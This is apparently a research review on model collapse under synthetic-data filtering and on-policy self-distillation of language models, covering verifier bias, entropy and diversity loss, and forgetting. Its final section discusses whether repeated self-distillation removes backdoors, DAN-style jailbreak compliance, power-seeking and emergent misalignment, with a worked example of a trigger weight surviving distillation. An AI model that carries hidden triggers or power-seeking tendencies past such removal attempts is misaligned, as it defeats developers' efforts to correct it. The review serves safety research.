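*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a filter that brings in outside information but has its own bias. A linear regression model generates labels, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains on the accepted labels. The verifier has an estimate of the true coefficients, its "knowledge center", and accepts a label if it lies within a certain distance of the value this estimate predicts. Yi and colleagues assume that the true coefficients lie within a known radius of the estimate.

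If the model's predictions lie above the verifier's, the filter rejects more high labels than low ones, which moves the average accepted label towards the verifier's estimate in each round. Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges to that estimate if the number of accepted labels grows from round to round, so that sampling noise fades. A stricter filter speeds up convergence but doesn't change the value the model converges to.

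A biased verifier makes a model worse sooner if the model starts out more accurate. Suppose the true value is 6, the verifier's estimate is 7 and each round moves the model halfway to that estimate. A model that starts at 10 moves to 8.5, 7.75 and 7.375, so its error falls from 4 towards 1. A model that starts at 5.5 moves to 6.25, 6.625 and 6.81, so its error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round and then grows towards 1.

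The perfect pass/fail filter needed only one round because the student reproduced the whole accepted distribution. Here, even an unbiased verifier with unlimited samples needs many rounds, because the student learns only the average label for each input. It then generates labels with fresh noise around that average, so there are always some for the filter to reject.

In a simulation with a biased verifier, the model approached the wrong coefficients over 60 rounds, as predicted. Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. A verifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones selected the most realistic tenth of the images of each digit. The best generator scored 21.2 on FID, which measures distance from real images, so lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6.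 Retraining without the filter severely degraded the images. The strongest verifier had been trained on all 60,000 real images, so its accept and reject decisions passed information from those images to the generator. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed.

In the third test, SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, summarized news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the filter kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written references. Scores rose for several rounds and then stabilized, whereas they fluctuated around their starting level without filtering. Because every round of selection used the human references, this result supports filtering by comparison with human data more than filtering in general.

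### How selection can remove variety from accumulating data

Adding generated data to the original data, rather than replacing the original data, normally keeps error from growing uncontrollably. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, show that selecting which generated data to keep can undo this protection. They consider institutions such as hospitals and banks, which cannot pool their records. A hospital that judges generated records by their similarity to those of its own patients will discard realistic records of the kinds of patients it rarely sees.

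In their model, the data follow a bell curve in one or more dimensions, and each round keeps a fixed share of the generated samples, those closest to a target. In one dimension, if the target is the centre of the curve and the filter keeps the closest half, the accepted samples have 14 per cent of the original variance. If each round replaces the data, the variance falls to 14 per cent of the original after one round, 2 per cent after two and 0.3 per cent after three. If the data accumulate, the variance falls more slowly because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. About 57 per cent remains after one round, 14 per cent after ten and 2 per cent after 100. Without selection, accumulation with 200 samples per round would keep about 99 per cent of the variance on average, however long the loop ran.

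Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero and the average goes to the target, provided the loop starts close enough to the target and stays close. The variance falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of rounds. It can disappear even if every sample the filter accepts is realistic, because the filter always prefers the same part of the range. As a remedy, they propose combining several institutions' data into a shared reference without exchanging the raw records.

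### Can confidence filtering prevent collapse?

In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that errors grow exponentially in recursive training without enough real data, but that a model can prevent this by filtering its outputs by internal confidence scores, even when all the training data are synthetic. According to Sumit and colleagues, the method uses the fixed base model to score several candidate answers to each prompt. The scoring standard therefore stays the same throughout training, and the filter selects among answers to the same prompt.

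The theorems of Fu, Qiao and Yi differ in their filters and in what they measure.

| Result | Source of the score | Setting | What the theorem tracks | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | confidence of the fixed base model | generative models, including language models | error | remains bounded |
| Qiao and colleagues | closeness to a fixed target | bell curve fitted to accumulating data | variance and average | variance vanishes, average reaches the target |
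| Yi and colleagues | an outside verifier, possibly biased | linear regression on new labels each round | distance from the verifier's estimate | model reaches the verifier's estimate |

These results are compatible because a model that gives a single good answer to every question can have low error but no variety. The regression model of Yi and colleagues cannot lose variety because its noise level is fixed, and they acknowledge that a single distance cannot capture both the quality and the diversity of a real generator.

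Sumit and colleagues tried a simpler filter in their trivia loop, keeping the half of each round's answers in which the current model was most confident. This selects between questions, so the model trains mainly on the ones it already finds easy. The filter sharpened the model faster than training on a random half for the same number of steps. The model kept 83 per cent of its entropy per round with the filter and 88 per cent with the random half. After five rounds, its confidence relative to its accuracy had risen by 4.6 percentage points with the filter and fallen by 0.3 points with the random half. Accuracy was almost the same, at 56.2 and 56.4 per cent. This shows that a confidence filter can make a model's confidence less trustworthy while barely changing its accuracy. The filter ran with only one seed, and it does not test Fu and colleagues' theorem, because their method uses a different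 scorer and does not select between the same things.

### Models that review their own code

Song and colleagues compared outside checks with self-review over five rounds, using four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, a model generated programs from a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. One outside filter accepted programs that compiled, meaning Python could parse them, and another applied fixed rules about length and repetition. One self-review filter kept the quarter of programs most predictable to the model, and the other kept the quarter for which the model most preferred "good" to "bad" as a verdict.

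The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first try. For each model, it shows the outside filter and the self-review filter that did best on HumanEval+ after five rounds.

| Model and benchmark | Start | No filter | Outside filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
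| Code Llama-7B, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 17.5 |

No loop kept more than about 61 per cent of its original score. Self-review did best on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, but two models did best on MBPP+ with no filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but these scores do not show that their outside filters were better than self-review.

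The outside filters did not test whether programs solved the problem. In the last round with the Qwen model, 90 per cent of the programs that passed the compile check ran successfully, compared with 33 per cent without a filter and 32 per cent under self-review, but a program can run without solving the problem. The compile check also rejected few candidates, needing about 5,600 to find 5,000, whereas self-review chose from 20,000. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the score's source from the effect of how strictly candidates were selected. A loop that accepts only programs that pass functional tests, like the one behind the gains in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, would test outside verification more fairly.

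A lack of filtering also cannot explain all of the decline. Long and colleagues' coding model became more accurate over five rounds without a filter, so the prompts and the amount of training must matter too.

Song and colleagues describe one way self-review can fail. If the model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, r is constant and cancels in the selection formula, so training is identical to training without a filter. They call this a rubber-stamp regime, and report that the good-or-bad score rose while correctness fell. High scores alone do not prove that selection has stopped, because a filter that always keeps the top quarter still selects whenever scores differ. Song and colleagues also prove that if the model's scores stay within 0.05 of a sound outside reviewer's, and that reviewer accepts at least half of the outputs, the two filters' training distributions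 differ in at most 10 per cent of their probability.

Their account of drift in representation space is mostly theoretical. They represent each program as a point, measure how widely the points spread in each direction, and assume that every round stretches or shrinks the spread by the same linear rule. If a round keeps 90 per cent of the variance in one direction and 60 per cent in another, the ratio of the first variance to the second grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, as in power iteration. The proof also requires the rule to act separately on each direction, which a general linear rule does not do. Because the map from programs to points stays fixed, the theory describes narrowing in what the model writes, not feature drift, which would change the map.

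### What internal signals can and cannot detect

A filter can use a model's confidence to catch occasional mistakes. If the model gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes are scattered, each mistake has a low probability and can be removed. The filter can also use entropy to find questions on which the model is undecided, and agreement between samples to find answers that several lines of reasoning support.

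None of these signals can detect an error when the model is as confident in it as in a correct answer. If two worlds contained the same model and the same question but had different correct answers, every probability and activation would be identical in both, so no signal computed from them could show which answer was correct. Internal signals are useful only to the extent that earlier training made them correlate with correctness, and that correlation can weaken as the loop continues. A classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's activations is a partial exception, because its training labels add outside information. But if the classifier stays fixed across rounds, repeated selection favours any error that it rates highly.

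*Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* tests a selection method called InFlow that combines several internal signals. The model first answers a set of questions without knowing the correct answers. InFlow records the activations at the answer token in every layer, and looks for other questions with similar activations on which the model was confident. Certainty is

1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities) / (largest possible entropy),

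so it is 0 for an even split and 1 for complete confidence. Three of these questions, with the model's own responses, go into the prompt as examples, and the model answers again. InFlow keeps the fifth of the questions on which the answer probabilities changed most, and trains the model to give the revised answers without the examples.

Unlike confidence filters, which select for agreement, this rule selects for change, on the reasoning that a student learns little from a teacher that already agrees with it. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent on 500 new questions for three of the four models tested.

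| Model | Before training | All questions | Most consistent answers | Largest change (InFlow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.5 | 58.9 | 59.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 59.9 | 62.7 | 60.3 | 63.1 |

InFlow beat selection by consistency on all three models, but compared with training on every question, it ranged from 1.5 points better to 0.4 points worse. Many of these differences are about as large as the variation between repeated tests. The measure of change is also symmetric, so a move from 80 per cent confidence in the right answer to 80 per cent in a wrong one scores as highly as the reverse. The method therefore relies on the added examples correcting more answers than they spoil.

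*Self-Trained Verification* starts from the finding that a model often cannot catch its own errors until it sees a reference solution. It trains the model as a verifier, using the judgments the model made with the reference. Unlike the internal signals, the reference does not depend on the model's own beliefs.

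## Self-distillation from a better-informed copy of the model

In on-policy self-distillation, a model answers a question, and a copy that is also given a reference solution or some feedback rates each token of the answer. Training then moves the model towards those ratings. This lets a reference solution guide every token, rather than only being used to grade the whole answer. "On-policy" means that the model being trained generates the training text, so it gets corrections at the points it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.

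### How one step works

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the student writes one whose range ends at n + 1. The feedback is "Don't include n." The same model, now acting as the teacher, reads the question, the feedback and the student's answer, and its probabilities at each position become the training targets. Most tokens stay about as likely as before, but "+ 1" becomes much less likely. The teacher generates no text, so it can process all positions in parallel.

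Suppose the student gave "+" a probability of 0.9 at that point and a closing bracket 0.1, while the informed teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With the most common loss, each token's score changes in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. The difference is -0.7 for "+" and 0.7 for the bracket, so the score of "+" falls and the bracket's score rises by the same amount. The student later has to answer without the feedback.

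Two groups proposed versions of this method within days of each other in January 2026. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced OPSD, in which the teacher receives a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher's weights stay at their starting values. In SDPO, by Hübotter and colleagues, the teacher receives feedback from the environment, such as an error message, or a correct attempt by the student at the same question. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, usually as a moving average.

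Both papers compare their method with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above their average. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, and the model learns nothing from a question when all the answers fail. On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers.

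Zhao and colleagues report that OPSD matches GRPO in competition mathematics while generating far fewer tokens. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, urge caution about such scores because OPSD's 43.9 per cent on AIME 2025 comes from the best checkpoint of a run that ended at 41.1 per cent, and the test has only 30 questions. They also cite timings of 20.6 seconds for one OPSD step and 11.2 seconds for one GRPO step.

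### What the extra context adds

A reference solution can expose errors that the model's own internal signals cannot detect. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measure the contribution of a context c as

I(y*; c | x) = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c),

where x is the question, y* is an ideal correct answer and H is entropy. If four answers are equally plausible from the question alone and the solution leaves only one, the context supplies two bits. An uninformed copy supplies none.

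An error message or a human-written solution in the teacher's context can contain facts that the model lacked. But when SDPO shows the teacher one of the student's own correct attempts, the only outside information is the checker's verdict that the attempt was correct, which a correctness filter also uses.

The student also has to reach a useful answer before the teacher can reinforce it. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained students with separate, fixed teachers that were not given solutions. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting student could solve 73 problems from three years of AIME. The trained students solved 65 and 63 of these, and no others, even though their single-attempt accuracy had risen. Feedback may help the student reach more solutions. On coding problems that the starting model almost never solved in 64 attempts,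 Hübotter and colleagues found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

Some of the teacher's knowledge cannot transfer to the student. Suppose two equally common kinds of problem look the same to the student at some step. The teacher, which also sees the solution, is certain that the next word is "add" for one kind and "multiply" for the other. The student matches these targets best by giving each word a probability of one half. Training can reduce its uncertainty only as far as the question allows.

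### Forward and reverse KL

Training needs a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It has two directions. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) the student's, then

forward KL = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)),

reverse KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)).

Forward KL heavily penalizes a student for giving little probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL heavily penalizes it for giving probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher.

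Suppose the teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. A student that had to make only this prediction could match it exactly. But the student uses the same weights in many contexts, so suppose they allow only two approximations here, one broad and one narrow.

| Student | Probabilities of A, B, C | Entropy (nats) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
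| Narrow | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours the broad student, which covers both modes but puts a third of its probability on B, where the teacher puts little. Reverse KL favours the narrow student, which avoids B but puts almost no probability on C. Forward KL therefore raises entropy above the teacher's 0.78 nats, while reverse KL lowers it below that.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that once training with forward KL has converged, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's average entropy plus the remaining divergence. The broad student satisfies this relation, since 0.78 + 0.32 = 1.10. Reverse KL doesn't guarantee it, and usually lowers entropy but can raise it when the teacher is too hard to imitate. If the student starts close to the teacher and can match it, forward and reverse KL give nearly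 the same updates.

In experiments with larger teachers, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the student or the teacher generated the training text. Changing which model generated the text had only a third to half as large an effect. The narrowing often associated with on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from reverse KL. OPSD uses forward KL, and SDPO uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise that compares both models with their average.

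### How lost entropy reaches the next teacher

A solution in the prompt makes the teacher's predictions more certain, so the student's predictions lose entropy as it learns to imitate them. If the teacher then takes its weights from the student, the teacher starts from the student's narrower predictions and narrows them again.

Suppose a model prefers one continuation to another by 60 to 40, and the teacher's extra context always doubles the odds. A student that fully matches a frozen teacher reaches 75 to 25 and stays there, and its entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.56 nats. If each student becomes the next teacher, the preference reaches about 92 to 8 after three rounds, and the entropy falls to 0.27 nats. These drops in entropy occur even without sampling noise. Updating the teacher also compounds useful lessons, so freezing it limits both the gains and the damage.

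Zucchet and Linderman tested this by training Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions with SDPO. Entropy collapsed when the teacher always used the student's current weights, and when reverse KL replaced the default divergence. A teacher updated at each step to a mix of 95 per cent its own previous weights and 5 per cent the student's behaved much like a frozen teacher and prevented the collapse. As long as entropy did not collapse, the settings changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. Each curve comes from a single training run.

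### Fewer ways to reach a correct answer

Stable entropy does not guarantee that a model keeps its different ways of solving problems. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied teachers that read a sampled correct answer. They derive the ideal student for reverse KL with a frozen teacher:

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(average of log(p₀(y | demonstration)/p₀(y)) / (1 + β)).

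Here p₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from it. The average is over the demonstrations the teacher might see. An answer gains probability if the demonstrations make it look more likely, and common answers gain most because the demonstrations tend to resemble them.

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, with probabilities of 30 and 10 per cent. Showing the model a demonstration of one solution doubles that solution's probability and halves the other's. Three quarters of the correct demonstrations show the more common solution, so with β = 0 the ratio of their probabilities rises from 3 to 6. Ideal reinforcement learning would reward both equally and leave the ratio at 3. If the new student then generates the demonstrations and serves as the next teacher, and demonstrations have the same effect as before, the ratio rises from 6 to about 16.

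Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO on science questions in four subjects. The self-distilled models used either one demonstration per answer or the average of three teachers with different demonstrations. The table gives results in per cent, averaged over subjects and three training runs.

| Model and method | pass@1 | pass@16 | Gain from 15 more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
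| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 | 5.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 | 22.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, one demonstration | 69.1 | 75.5 | 6.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B, three demonstrations | 68.7 | 75.3 | 6.6 |

These figures compare two training methods, so they do not show how much variety a model lost during training. On Qwen3-8B, self-distillation's advantage in pass@1 is within the variation between runs, but its disadvantage in pass@16 is much larger than that variation. One exception to the pattern is materials science, where the self-distilled Olmo models were ahead on both measures.

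A second task measured variety directly. Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a graph to a valid target. Several routes worked, each passing through a different category of words, such as birds or fruits. Self-distilled models used the fewest categories over 64 attempts, and they failed on altered graphs where the easy routes were no longer enough help. Showing the teacher more varied demonstrations from other models did not solve the problem.

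Token entropy misses this loss because it measures uncertainty about the next token, which may concern only the wording. Suppose one model always uses the same method but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at each of 100 positions. Its average entropy is 0.69 nats per token. Another model chooses between two equally likely methods at the first of 100 tokens and then writes a fixed text for each. Its average entropy is only 0.007 nats per token, although it uses twice as many methods. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16. These runs used SDPO's standard settings, which are close to those that kept entropy stable for Zucchet and Linderman.

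### Fewer expressions of doubt

A teacher model that is given the solution has little need to express uncertainty, and a student trained to imitate it may stop checking its work. Kim, Luo and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the model solved between one eighth and one half of the time, and varied the information it was given before answering. They counted how often its responses used ten words that often signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

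| What the model saw besides the question | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its working | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

To test whether the difference in style matters, they fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without access to the full solution. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8 per cent to 51.0 after training on answers written without the solution, and to 20.2 after training on those written with it. On MATH-500, an easier test, accuracy fell from 92.2 per cent to 90.9 and 65.5 respectively. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found declines in four models trained on their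 own reasoning without expressions of doubt. One model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 50 to 30 per cent.

On-policy training did less damage but did not remove the problem. When Kim, Luo and colleagues applied SDPO to about 14,000 mathematics problems with a frozen teacher that was given full solutions, performance fell by about 40 per cent on AIME 2024 and 15 per cent on AMC 2023. GRPO raised the scores slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0 on AIME and from 89.3 to 91.1 on AMC. With SDPO, performance fell less when the working was removed from the teacher's solutions.

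They also ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing such words can lower accuracy. However, the penalty reduced both expressions of doubt and the amount of reasoning, so the experiment does not fully separate their effects.

SDPO's gains in chemistry and coding, which seem to conflict with this result, came on a narrower range of problems. The chemistry training and test questions came from the same six main types. The coding experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, with additional hidden checks in the test. The mathematics tests contained new problems of many kinds. When Kim, Luo and colleagues used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B on at most 128 mathematics problems, the model learned those problems quickly and its answers shrank by up to a factor of eight. With 512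 problems, the shorter answers began to hurt even the training score relative to GRPO. On unseen tests, the model did worst when SDPO had trained it on the fewest problems.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, and also found gains only under narrow conditions. The gains depended on the teacher and student reasoning in compatible ways. Outside those conditions, answers grew longer without improving, accuracy declined or the model's behaviour collapsed.

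### Learning new skills and keeping old ones

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to teach a model new tasks without erasing earlier abilities. The teacher is given a demonstration of the new task, and the student answers without it. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. In three skill-learning tests, the models scored 70.2, 70.6 and 40.2 on the new task, and their averages on six earlier benchmarks were nearly equal, at 64.5, 65.4 and 65.4. The paper describes the loss as reverse KL, but Zucchet and Linderman found that the published code uses forward KL.

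*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation that represents reasoning as paths through a graph. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the student to follow an entire demonstrated path, and the paper proves that the probability of old correct paths that conflict with the new task goes to zero as training continues. Self-distillation with hints changes only a few points on the graph, so the student can keep learning new tasks and still find its old answers.

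These benefits are compatible with the losses in mathematics. The theory compares self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Kim, Luo and colleagues compare it with the untrained model and with GRPO. A method can cause less forgetting than fine-tuning and still leave a model worse than it was before training. An average over old benchmarks may also hide a decline on difficult problems or a loss of alternative solutions.

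*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) includes all of these baselines in one comparison. Jukić and Titov trained models on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on four others. Qwen3-8B averaged 51.9 per cent on the four tests before training, 39.4 after fine-tuning on solution-guided answers, 43.8 after self-distillation with forward KL and 53.6 after GRPO. Self-distillation therefore lost 8.1 points, compared with 12.5 for fine-tuning. But in the two other model families they tested, forward-KL self-distillation lost slightly more than fine-tuning did.

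### Limiting drift within one training run

Most evidence about these loops comes from single continuous runs, in which the teacher either stays frozen or changes during training. The on-policy experiments by Zhao, Hübotter, Zucchet, Nicolicioiu, Kim and Jukić and their colleagues all use such runs. Shenfeld and colleagues also update the teacher during training on a task instead of running separate rounds.

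Freezing the teacher is the simplest way to limit drift. Kim, Luo and colleagues found that it worked better than updating the teacher as a moving average that took in 5 per cent of the student's weights at each step. The moving average shortened answers further and lowered accuracy more. Zucchet and Linderman had found that the same rate behaved like a frozen teacher in chemistry. A teacher updated at this rate lags only about 20 steps behind the student, so the averaging slows the feedback but does not prevent it over a longer run. The two studies also measured different things on different tasks, and token entropy can stay stable while a model's style of reasoning changes.

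Jukić and Titov's method, GeoSD, weights the teacher's influence on each token by √(p × q), where p is the student's probability for that token and q is the teacher's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.81 and the student only 0.01, the weight is 0.09, whereas forward KL would use 0.81. The teacher therefore has little influence where the student's probability is very low. GeoSD also penalizes the student's predictions for moving away from those of a recent checkpoint, which it replaces every 64 updates. Finally, it adjusts each update according to how strongly that update would change the student's predictions.

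The full method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 61.4 to 82.7 per cent on new problems from the same source as the training data ("similar" in the table) and from 51.9 to 60.5 per cent on the four other tests ("other"). The table shows the effects of the teacher and the penalty, in per cent.

| Teacher | Similar, with penalty | Other, with penalty | Similar, no penalty | Other, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
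| Current student | 82.7 | 60.5 | 83.3 | 53.8 |
| Copy replaced every 125 updates | 81.9 | 60.8 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| Moving average | 82.1 | 61.2 | 82.6 | 56.4 |
| Frozen starting model | 76.3 | 57.9 | 77.0 | 55.7 |

Without the penalty, students generalized better with a slower or frozen teacher than with the current student as teacher. With it, all three moving teachers worked about equally well and beat the frozen one, from which the student learned less. The checkpoint has to move too, since penalizing distance from the original model throughout training reduced the scores to 71.8 and 55.6. The penalty also needs a suitable loss, because adding it and the adjusted updates to forward KL gave only 50.6 on the other tests, below the untrained model. *iSDFT* (2026) is a related method that sets how closely the student should follow the teacher at each token, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues'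 method aims for a complete match.

GeoSD also made agreement between answers a better sign of correctness. Jukić and Titov sampled 16 answers to each unfamiliar problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. As agreement rose from just above 60 per cent towards unanimity, the accuracy of the most common answer rose from 60 to 89 per cent under GeoSD but fell from 53 to 43 per cent under forward KL. A later round that filtered answers by agreement would therefore keep many wrong answers from the forward-KL model.

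### Limiting drift over several full rounds

In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three full rounds of self-distillation. In each round, a language-model agent attempted household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and wrote a summary of each attempt. A frozen copy of the agent then read the summaries and taught a student that did not see them. The student collected the next round's attempts and became the next teacher. The model in *Spatial-OPSD* had kept improving with this kind of schedule, but the schedule was not enough to keep the *ReSAIL* agent improving.

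The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks that Qwen3-8B completed successfully. The untrained agent succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time. OEL is designed to learn from successive periods of use, and SDPO runs here on stored attempts.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| OEL | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
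| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |

All four methods would have looked successful after a single round. Jin and colleagues trace the later decline partly to the model's worsening ability to use the summaries. Ordinary training teaches the student to act without a summary but does nothing to preserve how it acts with one, which the next round depends on. ReSAIL adds a retention loss that keeps the student's predictions close to the current teacher's when the student is given a summary. It also concentrates training on the 5 per cent of steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most.

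Experiments with Qwen3-4B and OEL tested step selection and retention separately and together. Selection alone raised first-round success on unfamiliar tasks from 47.1 to 61.5 per cent, but by the third round success had fallen to 37.8 per cent, about the same as without selection. Final success was 53.9 per cent with retention alone and 67.2 per cent with the full method. When Jin and colleagues gave the models the same summaries in every round, success from round one to round three fell from 61.5 to 44.8 per cent without retention and rose from 58.9 to 70.3 per cent with it.

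Preserving the predictions made without a summary worked almost as well for ordinary use, ending at 65.9 per cent, so much of the benefit may come from limiting change in general. The loops also used reverse KL, which collapsed entropy in Zucchet and Linderman's runs, so the choice of divergence may explain part of the decline. The reported error ranges cover only variation in how the trained models sample their actions. Three rounds are too few to show whether ReSAIL prevents decline or delays it.

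## Whether repeated self-distillation removes or passes on unwanted behaviour

If repeated self-distillation can erase useful abilities, it might also erase harmful ones. research_prime_space suggested this in *Penalize Model Complexity Via Self-Distillation*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The post argued that each round makes a model's function simpler, until it is essentially constant. Complex behaviour that does not help the model on the training data, such as seeking power, should therefore disappear after several rounds, leaving the simplest model that still does well on the test data.

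### How the author narrowed the proposal

Stephen Casper agreed in a comment that researchers should study distillation and network compression as ways to make models more robust and to remove backdoors. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Casper suggested testing whether self-distillation on ordinary prompts would protect a chatbot from "DAN" prompts, in which the user tells it to play a character that ignores its rules. He also suggested testing whether self-distillation could remove undetectable trojans.

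The author doubted that self-distillation would remove either a model's obedience to DAN prompts or its backdoors. Obeying a DAN prompt may be the simplest behaviour, because a model that follows every prompt doesn't need an exception for them. If nobody can feasibly find an input on which a backdoored model and a clean one differ, distilling either model gives the same result.

The backdoor argument implies that distillation helps when the student starts from new random weights, although the author took it as a reason to expect no benefit. If distilling the backdoored model gives the same student as distilling the clean one, that student has no backdoor. But a student that starts from the backdoored weights already matches its targets, so it keeps the backdoor.

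The author still expected self-distillation to help in only one case. If someone fine-tuned a developer's language model to be deceptive or power-seeking, self-distillation on the original dataset would undo the fine-tuning.

Another objection in the discussion was that power-seeking helps with many tasks, so good performance would preserve it. The author replied that power-seeking is likely in models that directly maximize rewards, which language models were not quite doing. That reply is weaker now that language models are routinely trained with reinforcement learning.

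### Why harmful behaviour need not disappear first

Mobahi and colleagues' theorem supports the claim that repeated rounds simplify a function, but only for regularized fits with a fixed kernel. The loop also removes weak directions first, and these are not necessarily the harmful ones. In the earlier three-direction example, if a harmful habit lies in the middle direction (d = 1) and a rare but useful skill lies in the weak one (d = 0.1), ten fits with c = 0.1 keep 39 per cent of the habit and 0.1 per cent of the skill.

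Research on emergent misalignment gives a reason to doubt that bad behaviour is needless complexity. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics too. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared this general solution with a narrow one that confines the bad behaviour to the fine-tuning topic. The general solution had a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations. Models could learn the narrow one when the training loss included a KL term. A pressure towards easily learned solutions could therefore favour general misalignment over narrow misalignment.

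With a fixed error tolerance, a pure self-distillation loop continues past the simplest model that still performs well until it reaches the zero function. Someone therefore has to choose the stopping point, and choosing it by test score protects only the abilities that the test measures. If a skill matters for one question in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 questions has a 90 per cent chance of containing none that need it, in which case the loop could remove the skill without lowering the score.

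### Behaviour on inputs the student never sees

Self-distillation gives the student no targets for inputs outside the distillation data. Suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If the distillation data never contain the trigger, w₂ doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero. A student that starts from the weights of a teacher with w₂ = 5 therefore keeps that value and the triggered behaviour, while a student that starts with w₂ near zero doesn't acquire the behaviour. A penalty on large weights would shrink w₂ in both.

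Real networks use the same weights for many inputs, so training on ordinary inputs can change how they respond to a trigger. The result depends on the starting weights and on inductive bias, a network's tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

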